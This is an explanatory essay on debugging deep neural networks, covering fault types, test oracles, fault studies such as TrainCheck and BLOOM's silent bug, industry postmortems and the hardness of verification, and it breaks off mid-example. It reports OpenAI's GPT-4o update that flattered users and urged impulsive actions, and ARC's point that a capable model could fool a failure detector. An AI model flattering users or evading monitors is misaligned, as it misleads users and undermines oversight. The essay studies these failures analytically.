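# Why deep neural networks are hard to debug

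## What it means to debug a neural network

Debugging means noticing that a program works incorrectly, finding out why, and fixing it. A deep neural network is an unusual program to debug because people write only a small part of it. They write code that defines the general form of a calculation, and an automatic procedure called training then sets the numbers used in it, called weights. A toy network may have thousands of weights, while a large language model has many billions. When the network gives bad answers, the cause may be in the code, in the way training went, or in what the network learned from its examples, and people often cannot tell which from the answers alone.

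### Networks, weights and training

A network is a graph in which each node does one small operation on numbers and passes on the result. The smallest example in Albarghouthi's textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) has two working nodes. The first computes 2x + 1 from the input x, and the second applies max(z, 0) to the result, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. An input of 3 gives 7, and an input of −2 gives 0. The 2 is a weight, the added 1 is a bias, and max(z, 0) is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU. Without a nonlinear function such as ReLU between them, any number of layers would be equivalent to a single multiplication and addition.

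Larger networks repeat the pattern in layers. Each neuron in a hidden layer (a layer between input and output) takes a weighted sum of all the numbers in the layer before it and applies ReLU. Width is the number of neurons in a layer, depth the number of layers. The plainest network of this type is the multilayer perceptron, and one small specimen will serve as the example from here on. It comes from Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*. It takes in 256 numbers, has 4 hidden layers of width 256, puts out 256 numbers and has no biases:

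M(x) = W₅ ReLU(W₄ ReLU(W₃ ReLU(W₂ ReLU(W₁ x))))

Each W is a grid of 256 × 256 weights, so the network has 5 × 256 × 256 = 327,680 weights. A forward pass runs the network once on one input. It takes one multiplication and one addition per weight, or 655,360 floating-point operations (FLOPs), and the 1,024 ReLUs add very little. A processor that performs a trillion operations per second could run about 1.5 million forward passes per second.

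Wu and colleagues left this network untrained, drawing each weight at random from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 2/256, a common starting point for training. The network therefore has no task, and its outputs cannot be wrong. It still gives a clean measure of compute, since a trained network of the same shape needs exactly as many operations per pass.

Training starts from random weights and needs a loss, a number that measures how bad an output is. For a classifier, which sorts inputs into categories, the usual loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the right category. At each step, the training program runs the network on a small batch of examples and averages their losses. It then computes the gradient, a set of numbers describing how that average would change if each weight moved a little, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction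 that lowers the average. This method is called stochastic gradient descent. If all goes well, the loss is low after enough steps, without anyone having chosen the value of any particular weight.

### Three kinds of fault

*Machine Learning Testing* (Zhang, Harman and colleagues, 2019), a survey of 144 papers, defines a bug as any imperfection that makes a machine learning system differ from what its users require. It sorts bugs by whether they occur in the data, the developer's program or the framework, which is the library of ready-made routines the program uses. For repairing bugs, it is more useful to sort them by what went wrong, which gives three types: program faults, training faults and learned faults.

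A program fault is a mistake in the code or hardware that keeps the computer from carrying out the calculation the developer intended. Few such mistakes stop the program. For example, the code may define a layer but never call it, or the developer may set up the optimizer (the routine that updates the weights) before replacing the network's last layer, so that the new layer never learns (Gwardys, 2026, *torchtest2*). The code still runs and the loss falls somewhat. Andrej Karpathy likewise writes in *A Recipe for Training Neural Networks* that a misconfigured network usually trains but works a bit worse than it should.

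The error can also lie below the developer's own code. *Demystifying the Silence of Correctness Bugs in PyTorch Compiler* (2026) deals with faults in the software that translates a network into instructions for the hardware. *TTrace* (2025) reports that when training runs across many processors, an error in computing data or exchanging it between them may produce a loss curve much like that of a correct run. Comparing the intermediate numbers directly is also difficult, because ordinary rounding errors are large enough to look like the effects of a bug.

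Finding a program fault means finding a calculation that breaks a rule it should obey. One of Gwardys's checks replaces the first item in a batch with a copy of the second and looks at the outputs for all the others, which should not change. They did change on GCViT, an image classifier in a widely used library, so the prediction for one picture depended on which other pictures were in the batch. Explaining the fault means tracing it to an operation, and repairing it means correcting that operation. This is ordinary, if tedious, debugging, but checks before training catch only some faults. Of 28 real bugs from the programmers' forum Stack Overflow that other researchers had reproduced, Gwardys judges that a tester run before training could catch only 3.

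In a training fault, the code does what the developer intended, but training still goes wrong. Steps that are too large can make the loss grow to infinity. A ReLU neuron can end up with a negative sum for every input, so it outputs zero, receives no gradient and stays inactive. These problems are not visible in the source code, so developers have to monitor the run. *Deep4ge* (2026) therefore collects 14,227 recorded training runs with deliberately injected faults in seven categories. According to *Fault Localisation and Repair for DL Systems* (2025), most tools for locating such faults collect measurements during training and compare them with preset rules. Repairing a fault means changing the settings or data and training again, which may take days.

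A learned fault is unwanted behaviour in a network whose program is correct and whose loss fell as expected. Albarghouthi's examples include a vehicle's vision system that misses a lightly vandalised stop sign, and a network that puts object A on top of B, B on top of C, and C on top of A. Mislabelled or missing training examples can also cause learned faults, since a correct program will fit the data it is given. Finding a learned fault requires inputs that trigger it, and explaining it requires identifying the training examples or weights that produced it. According to *Hazards in Deep Learning Testing* (2023), repairing it means retraining on additional data instead of editing the source code. The paper also notes that many similar faults lie close to any one learned fault, so a repair that handles only the reported input achieves very little.

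These three can look alike from the outside. *TFCheck* (2019) notes that a coding mistake can leave neurons stuck or untrained. The program fault then shows up as a training fault. In *Why is machine learning 'hard'?*, S. Zayd Enam recalls a loss that fell and then jumped back up at regular intervals. It looked like a data problem, but the cause was code that failed to shuffle the training set.

Enam also gives a rough count of the difficulty. Ordinary code can go wrong in its algorithm or its implementation, and machine learning adds the model and the data. With n possible mistakes in each, the number of combinations grows from n² to n⁴, or from 100 to 10,000 when n is 10. This surely overstates the work, because it assumes that someone debugging has to try combinations blindly, and Enam himself says that loss plots and intermediate values narrow the search. He also points to the delay of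 hours or days between a change and its result, which seems to me indisputable and adds more to the difficulty.

### Why there is often no line to fix

A programmer with a debugger can halt ordinary code at any line, read the variables, and find where a value first goes wrong. The programmer can also halt the example network and read every intermediate number, but can't tell what the 93rd number in the third layer should have been, because nobody gave it a meaning.

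The network's wiring makes debugging harder still. An input number can reach an output number through any neuron in each of the 4 hidden layers, which gives 256⁴, or about 4.3 billion, routes. With random weights, roughly half the neurons output zero on any given input, which leaves some 270 million routes. Each weight also lies on 4.3 billion routes between inputs and outputs, so changing one weight to fix one behaviour can disturb all the others. Retraining may change all 327,680 weights at once, and a reader learns almost nothing from comparing the old file with the new one.

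Despite this count, a behaviour may still have a local cause, since training may well concentrate some behaviours in a few neurons. But the network's structure does not guarantee this, whereas a programmer who divides code into functions gets a fair amount of separation by design. Zhang and colleagues similarly point out that it is hard to divide a network into units that one can test alone, and that an error in one part may grow or fade on its way to the output.

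### The test oracle problem

All of this assumes that somebody can recognise a wrong answer. Software engineers call whatever separates correct behaviour from incorrect a test oracle. Barr, Harman and colleagues, in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, define it as a function that accepts or rejects what a tester observes. The oracle for a program that squares its input is trivial, because the output must equal the input times itself. Alan Turing could prove in 1949 that a small routine computed factorials because factorials already had a mathematical definition. No such definition exists for "this picture contains a cat" or for a good translation from English to Hindi. Albarghouthi observes that people turn to deep learning for these tasks because they cannot write the function down.

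The usual substitute is human judgement. People label a sample of inputs with the right answers, then use the network's rate of agreement with those labels to estimate how often it is correct on other inputs. Labelling costs money and sometimes requires expertise, and the labels cover only that sample. Another substitute is to build several systems for the same task and treat disagreement between them as a sign of error. *Software Testing for Machine Learning* (2022) notes that this multiplies the cost and that independently built systems can share the same mistake.

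Partial oracles are rules that can catch some errors even when the tester doesn't know the right answers. A tester who cannot define "cat" can still require that altering a few pixels not change how a picture of a cat is classified, or that one object not be both above and below another. Other rules come from arithmetic. An untrained classifier with C categories should spread its probability about evenly, so its loss should start near ln C, which is 2.3 for ten categories. A very different figure suggests that something is wrong before training has begun. A network can satisfy all these rules and still misclassify images.

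### The questions a debugger asks

Suppose that an oracle does exist, in the form of a failure detector C that gives 1 for a bad output and 0 for an acceptable one. Write M for the network and D for the input distribution, meaning the probabilities with which different inputs x occur. The basic questions are then these:

1. What is the average output, E[M(x)] for x from D? This one needs no oracle, and it makes sense even for the random example network, where Wu and colleagues let D be 256 independent normal numbers with mean 0 and variance 1.
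2. How often does the network fail? The failure probability is E[C(M(x))], which is again an average, now of zeros and ones.
3. Does any input in a stated set make it fail? The set might be every picture within a small distance δ of a given photograph.
4. What in the training data or the weights caused a behaviour? Read literally, this asks what the network would have done had an example been absent or a weight been different.
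5. Did a repair work? The debugger has to put the earlier questions again to the new weights, and must also check behaviour that was fine before.

The failure probability and the average output are average-case questions, and their answers depend on D. A network that rarely fails on one distribution may fail constantly after a distribution shift, when the inputs in use differ from those in testing. The question about a set is a worst-case question. Its answer doesn't depend on how likely each input is, so a single bad input among billions is enough to decide it. Which kind of question matters depends largely on where the inputs come from. If they come from ordinary weather and traffic, a car maker needs to know the failure rate and have some assurance that the test roads resemble the real ones. If a vandal with a can of paint chooses them, a low failure rate offers little assurance, because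 the vandal can pick the rare inputs that make the network fail.

These questions also differ in how much computation they take to answer. The standard way to estimate an average is Monte Carlo sampling, which runs the network on random inputs and averages the results. The typical error shrinks with the square root of the number of runs, so estimating the example network's average output to within 1% of the output's standard deviation takes about 10,000 passes, or 6.6 billion FLOPs, which is a trivial amount of computing. Rare failures take more runs to measure, since a failure with probability p turns up only about once in 1/p runs. Sampling can settle a worst-case question only if it happens to hit a failure, and settling such questions exactly for ReLU networks is NP-hard, which means that no known method is fast on every case.

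A debugger's options also depend on access to the network. Black-box methods use only inputs and outputs, which is all that an outside customer of a hosted model usually has. White-box methods also use the weights or the numbers computed inside the network. *Competing with sampling*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), illustrates how the extra access might help. In its example, a detector reports a catastrophe only if three conditions all hold, each with a probability of one in a million. Someone who knows from the internal structure that the conditions are independent can estimate each probability separately and multiply them to get 10⁻¹⁸, using about 3 million samples. Sampling without that knowledge would take around 10¹⁸. The shortcut depends on the conditions being independent, which a debugger would have to establish first. ARC concedes that real networks will have far more complicated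 structure, probably too complicated for a person to follow, that the detector may be imperfect, and that a sufficiently capable model could find outputs that fool it.

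## Faults reported by developers and operators

In *Why is machine learning 'hard'?*, Enam illustrates his four sources of error (algorithm, implementation, model and data) with a simple classifier that draws a straight boundary between two categories. The formula that updates its weights may be wrong, the code may compute the inputs incorrectly, or the labels may be noisy. Even if all of these are correct, the true boundary may be curved, so no straight line can separate the categories well. The developer sees poor accuracy in every case. Because results arrive slowly, developers often run several experiments at once, but Enam notes that the lessons of one experiment then come too late to help in designing the others.

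Enam wrote from experience and did not count faults. Several research groups have tried to count them, and a few companies have published detailed accounts of faults in their own products.

### What developers say goes wrong

For *Taxonomy of Real Faults in Deep Learning Systems* (2019), Humbatova, Jahangirova and colleagues read 477 Stack Overflow discussions and 582 GitHub records of problems and fixes, all about TensorFlow, Keras and PyTorch, then the most popular frameworks. Only 149 of the 1,059 described a fault specific to deep learning. In an earlier trial sample of 100 GitHub records, 97 were about generic programming mistakes. The researchers then interviewed 20 people who build deep learning systems, half of them academics, which brought the total to 375 reported faults of 92 types.

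The faults reported in interviews differed a lot from those in the written records. The most frequent fault in the written records was a tensor (a grid of numbers) of the wrong shape, with 21 cases against 5 in the interviews. Interviewees talked mostly about data. They mentioned missing preprocessing 22 times, too little training data 14 times and wrong labels 12 times, compared with 11, 0 and 1 cases in the written records. This is probably because a shape error often stops the program with a message that someone can paste into a forum, while people on a forum can't tell whether a private dataset is too small. One interviewee called forum questions and professional work "two worlds, completely different worlds". Easy faults are overrepresented in public bug reports, so the reports alone are a poor basis for judging how difficult debugging is.

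The researchers also asked another 21 developers which faults they had met. Those who had met a fault rated how serious it was and how much effort it took to find and fix. Some of the answers:

| Type of fault | Had met it | Rated it critical | Rated the effort high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data (amount and quality) | 95% | 61% | 78% |
| Training process | 68% | 46% | 54% |
| Hyperparameters (settings the developer chooses, such as step size) | 86% | 11% | 44% |
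| Preprocessing of training data | 86% | 28% | 33% |
| Properties of a layer | 76% | 13% | 6% |
| Wrong tensor shape | 67% | 21% | 0% |

With 21 respondents, one person's answer changes a percentage in the first column by about 5 points and in the other columns by more, so small differences are not meaningful. The gap between 78% and 0% is harder to attribute to chance.

Zohra and Johnson (2025) asked similar questions of far fewer people in *An Investigation into Maintenance Support for Neural Networks*. Their sign-up form drew 228 responses, but the findings so far come from interviews with four academic researchers, one of whom had also worked in industry. Interviewees again reported bad input data as one of the most common causes of failure, and they often checked tensor shapes by hand at successive points in the program. One had found that a network performed badly on names associated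 with a certain ethnicity, so they found more data containing such names and retrained the network.

The four interviewees used services such as Weights & Biases and Comet ML, which plot measurements from training runs. They also used print statements and their own scripts, and one preferred to have ChatGPT write the debugging code. The plots helped them see that something was wrong, but they wanted more help finding out why. One asked for a tool that would respond to a rising test loss by suggesting a lower learning rate (smaller steps) or more data. Another doubted that any all-in-one tool would last, because each added function relies on another assumption about the data that may later fail. Four interviews are too few to show how common these practices and views are.

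### Faults that leave training running

A silent fault lowers the quality of the result but does not stop training or produce an error message. One of Humbatova's interviewees, who had loaded data with its channels in the wrong position, said of the program, "I actually don't understand how it even ran but it did".

Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Training with Confidence*, collected 88 silent errors with known causes, 70 from GitHub, 16 from forums and 2 from industrial reports. The developer's own code caused 32% of them and the framework another 32%. Mathematical routines and hardware each accounted for 12%, and compilers for 8%. The framework's share may well be too high, because the researchers searched the places where people report framework bugs. Even so, a developer who checks every line of their own program rules out perhaps a third of the possible sources.

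The main example is BLOOM, a language model with 176 billion weights that trained on 384 graphics processors (GPUs) for three and a half months in 2022. The training software split the large layers across GPUs but gave each GPU its own copy of certain small layers, called LayerNorms, which were supposed to stay identical. The optimizer used gradient clipping, which scales down gradients that are too large, but a bug made it clip the LayerNorm gradients on the first GPU only, so the copies slowly drifted apart.

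The loss looked normal, presumably because the GPUs kept using the copies they had trained with. The damage appears when someone merges the copies into one file to use the model. Jiang and colleagues reproduced the bug in a small language model and found that merging raised the loss on test data by 2.7% after 2,000 training steps and by 4.7% after 4,000. The BLOOM team took 10 days to notice the drift. Accounts differ on how long the repair took. The paper gives 9 more days in one place and 12 in another, and the slides by Jiang and colleagues give 4.

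Developers mostly watch the loss and the accuracy, but neither reliably reveals a fault, because both fluctuate in healthy runs and can keep changing in broken ones. In one forum case, the code enlarged images to 1,024 pixels a side instead of 224, giving about 21 times as many pixels to process, yet the loss and accuracy still moved from step to step. Developers can also miss visible signs of a fault. During the training of BloombergGPT, a language model for finance, the loss stayed flat for seven days before a developer noticed.

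### Checking a training run automatically

Ben Braiek and Khomh (2022), in *Testing Feedforward Neural Networks Training Programs*, argue that a wrong prediction reveals little about the program, because correct programs also produce imperfect networks and nobody knows in advance what accuracy a correct program should reach. Their tool, TheDeepChecker, instead checks rules that a correct run has to obey, in three phases. Before training, it examines the input data, the starting weights and the starting loss. It then trains on a single batch, which a working program should be able to fit almost perfectly. During full training, it monitors learning and reports any rule that the run breaks.

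Ben Braiek and Khomh tested the tool on programs into which they had inserted faults, and on 20 real faulty programs, half from Stack Overflow and half from GitHub. They report that it detected unstable learning more accurately than Amazon's SageMaker Debugger, which applies rules to the logs of a run, and that it covered additional bugs. The results on inserted faults need some caution, because artificial faults may not represent real ones. When Humbatova and colleagues compared their 92 types of real fault with the artificial faults that researchers were then using, only 6 types had a counterpart. Ben Braiek and Khomh drew their inserted faults from a taxonomy of real faults, which lessens this concern.

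People wrote TheDeepChecker's rules by hand. Jiang and colleagues wanted rules for software that changes constantly, so their system, TrainCheck, infers them from runs that work:

1. TrainCheck records a healthy run, such as an official tutorial. It logs which library functions the program calls, with what arguments, and how the model and optimizer change. For the tensors themselves it stores only a short fingerprint, since saving all the numbers would be far too slow.
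2. It proposes rules from a small set of templates. One template requires two quantities to stay equal. Another requires one event to happen during another, as when a call to the optimizer must change the weights.
3. It sorts the recorded cases into those where a proposed rule held and those where it didn't, and searches for a condition that separates them. If it finds none, it discards the rule.
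4. During a new run, it records only what the chosen rules need. Whenever a rule's condition is met and the rule fails, it raises an alarm and names the rule.

In the BLOOM case, it matters a great deal that TrainCheck searches for the condition under which a rule holds. The rule "weights should be equal on different GPUs" is false for most weights, because the software splits most layers across GPUs. In the recorded run, the rule held once for every 38 times it failed, so a tool that kept only statistically frequent patterns would have discarded it. From a run on 2 GPUs, TrainCheck inferred that the rule held for weights marked as unsplit, the same weights that the bug damaged. In a reproduction of the bug, clipping first went wrong at the second training step, and TrainCheck raised the alarm at the third.

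Jiang and colleagues reproduced 20 real errors, 6 of them from their own collection, to test their tool TrainCheck. It caught 18 within one training step, identifying the exact cause in 10 cases and a place close to it in the other 8. Detectors that monitored the loss, accuracy and gradient size caught 2 in total, and a checker for tensor shapes caught 1.

TrainCheck missed two faults. In one, the program miscalculated the total number of training steps and stopped early, although every step it took was correct. TrainCheck doesn't track plain Python numbers such as that total. In the other, the function that saves the model corrupted the saved copy. TrainCheck monitors the model and the optimizer, so it didn't detect an error confined to that function.

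The figure of 18 out of 20 also depends on having good examples to learn from. When the researchers drew five tutorials at random from the relevant frameworks, the rules caught on average 76% of the errors that TrainCheck had found before. One of these errors involved a feature that only 1 of the 15 available tutorials used. False alarms were fairly rare. When TrainCheck had learned from five or six examples, fewer than 2% of its rules misfired on 63 programs without known bugs. But a developer may still have many alarms to check. One faulty program set off 100, of which 52 were genuine. Most of the genuine alarms showed that the optimizer never updated anything, because the user had created it before wrapping the model for use on several processors.

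Checking 100 rules usually slowed realistic runs by less than 2%, which is little compared with 10 days on 384 GPUs. For this type of fault, much of the difficulty seems to come from a lack of tools. TrainCheck can't inspect compiled code, however, and because it stores fingerprints instead of values, it can't detect when a badly chosen setting makes the numbers unstable. In later work, Gwardys injects silent bugs into healthy models to test which checking tools detect them, and *Plumbline* (2026), on validating language-model training, cites nnTrace, a successor to TTrace that looks for silent bugs in runs spread over many processors.

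### Three overlapping bugs at Anthropic

Faults can also arise after training, in the software that runs a finished network for its users. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes a case in which some users complained in early August 2025 that Claude models were giving worse answers. Anthropic couldn't at first tell these complaints from the usual variation in feedback, and opened an investigation only in late August. Some users evidently suspected the company of saving on computing, but Anthropic denies that it ever lowers quality because of demand or server load. The investigation found three unrelated bugs.

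From 5 August, a routing error sent about 0.8% of requests for Anthropic's Sonnet 4 model to servers set up for much longer texts. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic distributed traffic made the error far more common, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of these requests. On 25 August, a wrong setting on servers that use Google's TPU chips began to insert Thai or Chinese characters into some English answers, or obvious syntax errors into code.

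The remaining bug affected how the model chose tokens (words or parts of words). A language model writes one token at a time. It assigns every possible token a probability, and a sampler picks at random from the likeliest ones. In December 2024 Anthropic noticed that the sampler sometimes lost the likeliest token, and patched around the problem. Its engineers later traced this to a rounding mismatch. Parts of the program used 16-bit numbers and others used 32-bit numbers, which led to different results for which token was likeliest. In late August 2025 the engineers corrected the mismatch and removed the patch, which they thought they no longer needed. But the patch had also been hiding a compiler bug that sometimes made a fast, approximate routine for finding the likeliest tokens return completely wrong results. The routine worked correctly on ordinary processors, but on the TPUs its behaviour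 changed depending on which operations ran before or after it and whether debugging tools were on.

Existing tests missed these bugs partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a wrong token does not always spoil the final answer that a benchmark scores. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read, and each bug produced different symptoms on different hardware at different rates, so the complaints did not point to a single cause.

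The fault was also hard to detect with benchmarks. On a benchmark of 1,000 questions where a model gets 80% right, chance alone moves the score by about 1.3 percentage points. A fault on 0.8% of requests can lower the score by at most 0.8 points, even if it ruins every answer it affects. It has no effect on the score if the test requests bypass the faulty router. Anthropic now plans to run evaluations continuously on its production systems, which suggests that many earlier evaluations did not run there. The fault affected some users repeatedly, because the router tended to send a person's follow-up messages to the same wrong server. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, the company's programming tool, during this period had at least one message misrouted.

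Anthropic deployed the routing fix on 4 September, 30 days after the bug appeared. It removed the setting that caused the stray characters after 8 days. It rolled back the sampler change on Haiku 3.5, a small model, on 4 September, and on Opus 3 on 12 September after noticing complaints that fitted the same bug. In *Model output quality* (2025), the public log of the incident, Anthropic announced on 12 September that it had identified the root causes. Engineers could never reproduce the compiler bug on Sonnet 4, but they rolled back the change there as a precaution.

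These were all program faults in the sense used earlier, because nobody had changed the weights. To outside observers, the model seemed to have become less capable.

### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. On the night of Sunday 27 April the company changed the system prompt (the hidden instructions that accompany every conversation). On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

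This symptom took two or three days to recognise, compared with weeks at Anthropic. The cause is much less certain. OpenAI had combined several changes, including some intended to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data, and each had looked beneficial when tested alone. One change added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes to the scoring used in reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which the model writes answers, a scoring procedure rates them, and training makes highly rated answers more likely. In what it calls an early assessment, OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main score, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the votes probably favoured agreeable answers.

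In its first statement, quoted by Willison (2025), OpenAI attributed the behaviour to focusing too much on short-term feedback, which fits the later account but is vaguer. Fortune (2025) reports that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted the system prompt before and after the withdrawal and found changes that could explain the flattery. This is weak evidence because OpenAI had rewritten the prompt on the Sunday night to suppress the behaviour, so the two versions would be expected to differ whether or not the original prompt caused it.

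A direct test would retrain the model several times, leaving out a different change each time. If the changes acted only in combination, as OpenAI suspects, each combination would need its own training run, and even three changes have eight possible combinations. OpenAI mentions no such experiment.

The update had passed OpenAI's standard tests of ability and behaviour and done well in an A/B test, which gives a new version to a small group of users and compares the results. None of the tests OpenAI used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because the measured results were good, a decision it now calls wrong.

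Another weakness of the A/B test seems to me the most important. The test relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes, and the update had trained the model partly on such votes. If users tend to reward flattery, a flattering model will do well in both training and the test, so the test can't expose what the training got wrong, which is an example of the test oracle problem. TrainCheck probably wouldn't have helped either, because nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that the training code broke any rule. The code trained the model to earn a high score, but the score was a poor measure of what the company wanted.

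### A similar case in 2026

In April 2026, after about six weeks of complaints, Anthropic published another postmortem, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*. It again found three separate causes, this time in the software around the model. LeadDev dates the first to 4 March, when Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning the model did before answering, so that users would wait less. It dates the second to 26 March, when Anthropic introduced a bug that made the model lose its earlier reasoning. It dates the third to 16 April, when Anthropic added an instruction that limited the model to 25 words between tool calls, which measurably worsened its code.

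Engineers had meant to clear old reasoning once, when a user came back to a session after more than an hour. The March bug cleared it at every turn for the rest of the session, so Claude seemed forgetful and repetitive (quoted in Willison, 2026). InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) explains that each change reached a different part of the traffic on its own schedule, so users described very different symptoms.

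Anthropic resolved the last of the three problems on 20 April, 47 days after the first change. The service that gives other companies' programs direct access to the models was unaffected, so Anthropic could immediately narrow its search to the surrounding software. Two of the three causes were Anthropic's own decisions, which the code carried out correctly, rather than coding mistakes.

### Faults that nobody reports

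Somebody had to notice every fault described so far, and most of the studies also required that somebody had explained it. Humbatova and colleagues took only forum questions with an accepted answer, and labelled a case "unclear" when they couldn't trace its cause. Jiang and colleagues left out reports that were incomplete or poorly understood. *Real Faults in Deep Learning Fault Benchmarks* (2024) classifies faults by comparing the faulty code with the repaired code, which is possible only after a repair. Samples like these show what kinds of fault exist, but not what share of the networks in use contain one. They also probably make debugging look easier than it is, because they leave out the hardest cases.

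TrainCheck found 6 bugs with previously unknown causes in programs that the researchers had picked from open complaints on GitHub, so a user had already noticed something wrong in each case. The company postmortems also began with complaints, and people complain about faults that are frequent or easy to notice. A wrong but plausible answer that reaches one user in a million would not prompt such complaints. Even on BLOOM, a project with many engineers and a public log, the team found the drift by chance while investigating a different error.

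## Proving properties of a network, and how hard it is

Verification can settle a worst-case question about a network before anyone notices a symptom. A verification query consists of a network N, a set X of inputs and a set Y of permitted outputs, and the question is whether N(x) lies in Y for every x in X. For example, X might contain every picture in which each pixel differs from a given photograph by at most 2/255 of the brightness range, and Y every output that ranks "stop sign" first. Researchers call this property local robustness. Other queries cover much wider sets of inputs. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) studied 45 small networks that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions, and proved, for example, that the advice is always "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is far enough away.

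One forward pass is enough to check a counterexample (an input in X with a forbidden output), but a proof that the property holds has to cover infinitely many inputs. Katz and colleagues argued that for ReLU networks, deciding whether a counterexample exists is NP-complete. This means that a proposed solution can be checked quickly, and that every other problem with quickly checkable solutions, including many in scheduling, routing and logic, can be rewritten as this one. Most computer scientists doubt that any NP-complete problem can be solved in polynomial time, meaning time that grows only as a power of the problem's size.

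### A logic problem written as a network

The proof starts from a logic problem called 3SAT. A formula consists of clauses such as (x1 or not x2 or x3), each with three variables or negated variables, and the question is whether some choice of true and false makes every clause true. Write 1 for true and 0 for false. Then "not x2" becomes 1 − x2, and the clause becomes

1 − ReLU(1 − (x1 + (1 − x2) + x3))

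The inner bracket counts how many of the three parts are true. If at least one is true, the ReLU receives zero or a negative number and outputs 0, so the clause has the value 1. All three parts are false only when x1 = 0, x2 = 1 and x3 = 0. The ReLU then receives 1 and the clause has the value 0. Using the count itself as the clause's value wouldn't work, because a 2 or 3 from one clause could hide a 0 from another.

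The network's last step adds up the clause values. With m clauses, the output is m exactly when every clause is true, so asking whether the output can equal m is the original logic problem. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, use the example

(x0 or x1 or x2) and (not x0 or x1 or not x2) and (not x1 or x2 or x3)

Each clause rules out 2 of the 16 possible assignments, and no two clauses rule out the same one, so the remaining 10 give an output of 3. The translation needs only one ReLU per clause. A verifier that was fast on every ReLU network would therefore also solve every 3SAT formula quickly.

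Counting the inputs that give the output m is harder still. An exact count shows whether any such input exists, so counting is at least as hard as deciding whether one exists. Counting can be hard even when deciding is trivial. For example, a formula without any "not" is true when every variable is 1, but nobody knows a fast general way to count its solutions. If the inputs are random bits and "all clauses true" is the failure, the failure probability is the count divided by the number of assignments, or 10/16 in the example. Computing a failure probability exactly is therefore at least as hard as verification, although sampling gives a good approximation when failures are common.

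### What continuous inputs need

The inputs of a real network can take any value in a range, which breaks the construction above. If every variable is 1/2, every negated variable is also 1/2, the sum in each clause is 1.5, and every clause has the value 1. Every formula would then appear satisfiable, including contradictory ones. The construction therefore needs extra neurons that restrict the inputs to 0 and 1.

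Katz and colleagues added a device for each input that computes ReLU(ε − x) + ReLU(x − 1 + ε), where ε is a very small number, and required the result to lie between 0 and ε. They intended this to keep x within ε of 0 or 1. Sälzer and Lange show that it excludes nothing. With ε = 0.1 and x = 0.5, for instance, the result is 0, which the rule permits. They replace it with

ReLU(1/2 − x) + ReLU(x − 1/2) − 1/2

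which is the distance of x from 1/2, minus 1/2. It equals 0 only when x is 0 or 1, so requiring it to be 0 for every input repairs the proof. Katz and colleagues made a different repair in a later version of their article.

The other half of the original proof also had a gap. It relied on guessing an input and running the network on it, but a real number can have infinitely many digits, so the check might not be quick. Sälzer and Lange instead guess whether each ReLU's input is negative. Fixing those guesses makes the whole network linear, so finding a suitable input becomes a linear program, which computers can solve in polynomial time. The difficulty therefore comes from the ReLUs. Sälzer and Lange show that if the number of ReLUs is bounded by a constant, the whole problem takes polynomial time, however many weights the network has.

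They also show that the problem is NP-hard even for networks with one hidden layer and one output. In deeper networks, it remains NP-hard when the weights and biases take only three values (zero, one positive number and one negative number), or when each neuron has at most two inputs with non-zero weights.

### Sensitivity, explanations, circuits and transformers

Other facts that a debugger might want are hard to compute for the same reason. In Sälzer and Lange's network with one hidden layer, each of the n inputs lies between 0 and 1, and the output is

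y(x) = (sum over inputs of |xᵢ − 1/2|) − (sum over clauses of ReLU(1 − number of true parts))

Each input contributes at most 1/2, and only at 0 or 1, so y reaches n/2 only at an assignment that satisfies the formula. If no such assignment exists, y never exceeds n/2 − 1. Moving an input a distance d away from 0 or 1 lowers the first sum by d, and can reduce the penalty for a broken clause by at most d, so fractional values gain nothing. Now add one more ReLU:

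g(x) = ReLU(y(x) − n/2 + 1)

If the formula has a solution, g equals 1 at that solution; otherwise, g is 0 for every permitted input. When every input value is 1/2, g is 0 in both cases, because y is then 0 and n is at least 3.

The Lipschitz constant of a network is the largest ratio of a change in output to the change in input that caused it. A small constant would guarantee that small disturbances have small effects. Over the permitted inputs, the constant of g is zero if the formula has no solution and positive if it has one. It is therefore NP-hard to compute the constant of a ReLU network with two hidden layers over such a set, or even to approximate it to within any fixed factor, since any such approximation would distinguish zero from a positive number.

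A minimal explanation is the smallest set of input values that, if held fixed, guarantees the output whatever the other inputs are. When every input is 1/2, g outputs 0. The minimal explanation for this output is empty exactly when g is 0 everywhere, so finding it also determines whether the formula is satisfiable. Even checking one proposed explanation is a verification query.

A circuit here is a set of neurons that reproduces the network's behaviour when all the other neurons are set to zero. The same example shows that finding the smallest circuit that is correct on a whole continuous set of inputs is NP-hard too, because the empty circuit outputs 0, which is correct on every permitted input exactly when the formula has no solution. A researcher who needs agreement only on a fixed list of test inputs can check each candidate circuit with one forward pass per input, but a network with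 s neurons has 2ˢ candidates.

A transformer, the usual architecture for language models, alternates attention layers, which move information between positions in a text, with feed-forward layers. A feed-forward layer with ReLUs is a network with one hidden layer. A transformer with no normalisation steps, whose attention layers output zero, can therefore contain any of Sälzer and Lange's one-hidden-layer networks, so verifying transformers on continuous inputs of fixed length is NP-hard. Their argument that verification is also in NP does not carry over, because attention uses exponentials, and fixing which ReLUs are active no longer leaves a linear program. If the input is a fixed number of tokens, a computer can in principle try every possible input, but ten tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 already allow about 10⁴⁷ inputs.

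### Bounding and splitting

Despite these results, most verifiers work by a simple method. They calculate a range that must contain every output, and divide the input set into smaller pieces when that range is too wide. The function

f(x) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), with x between −1 and 1

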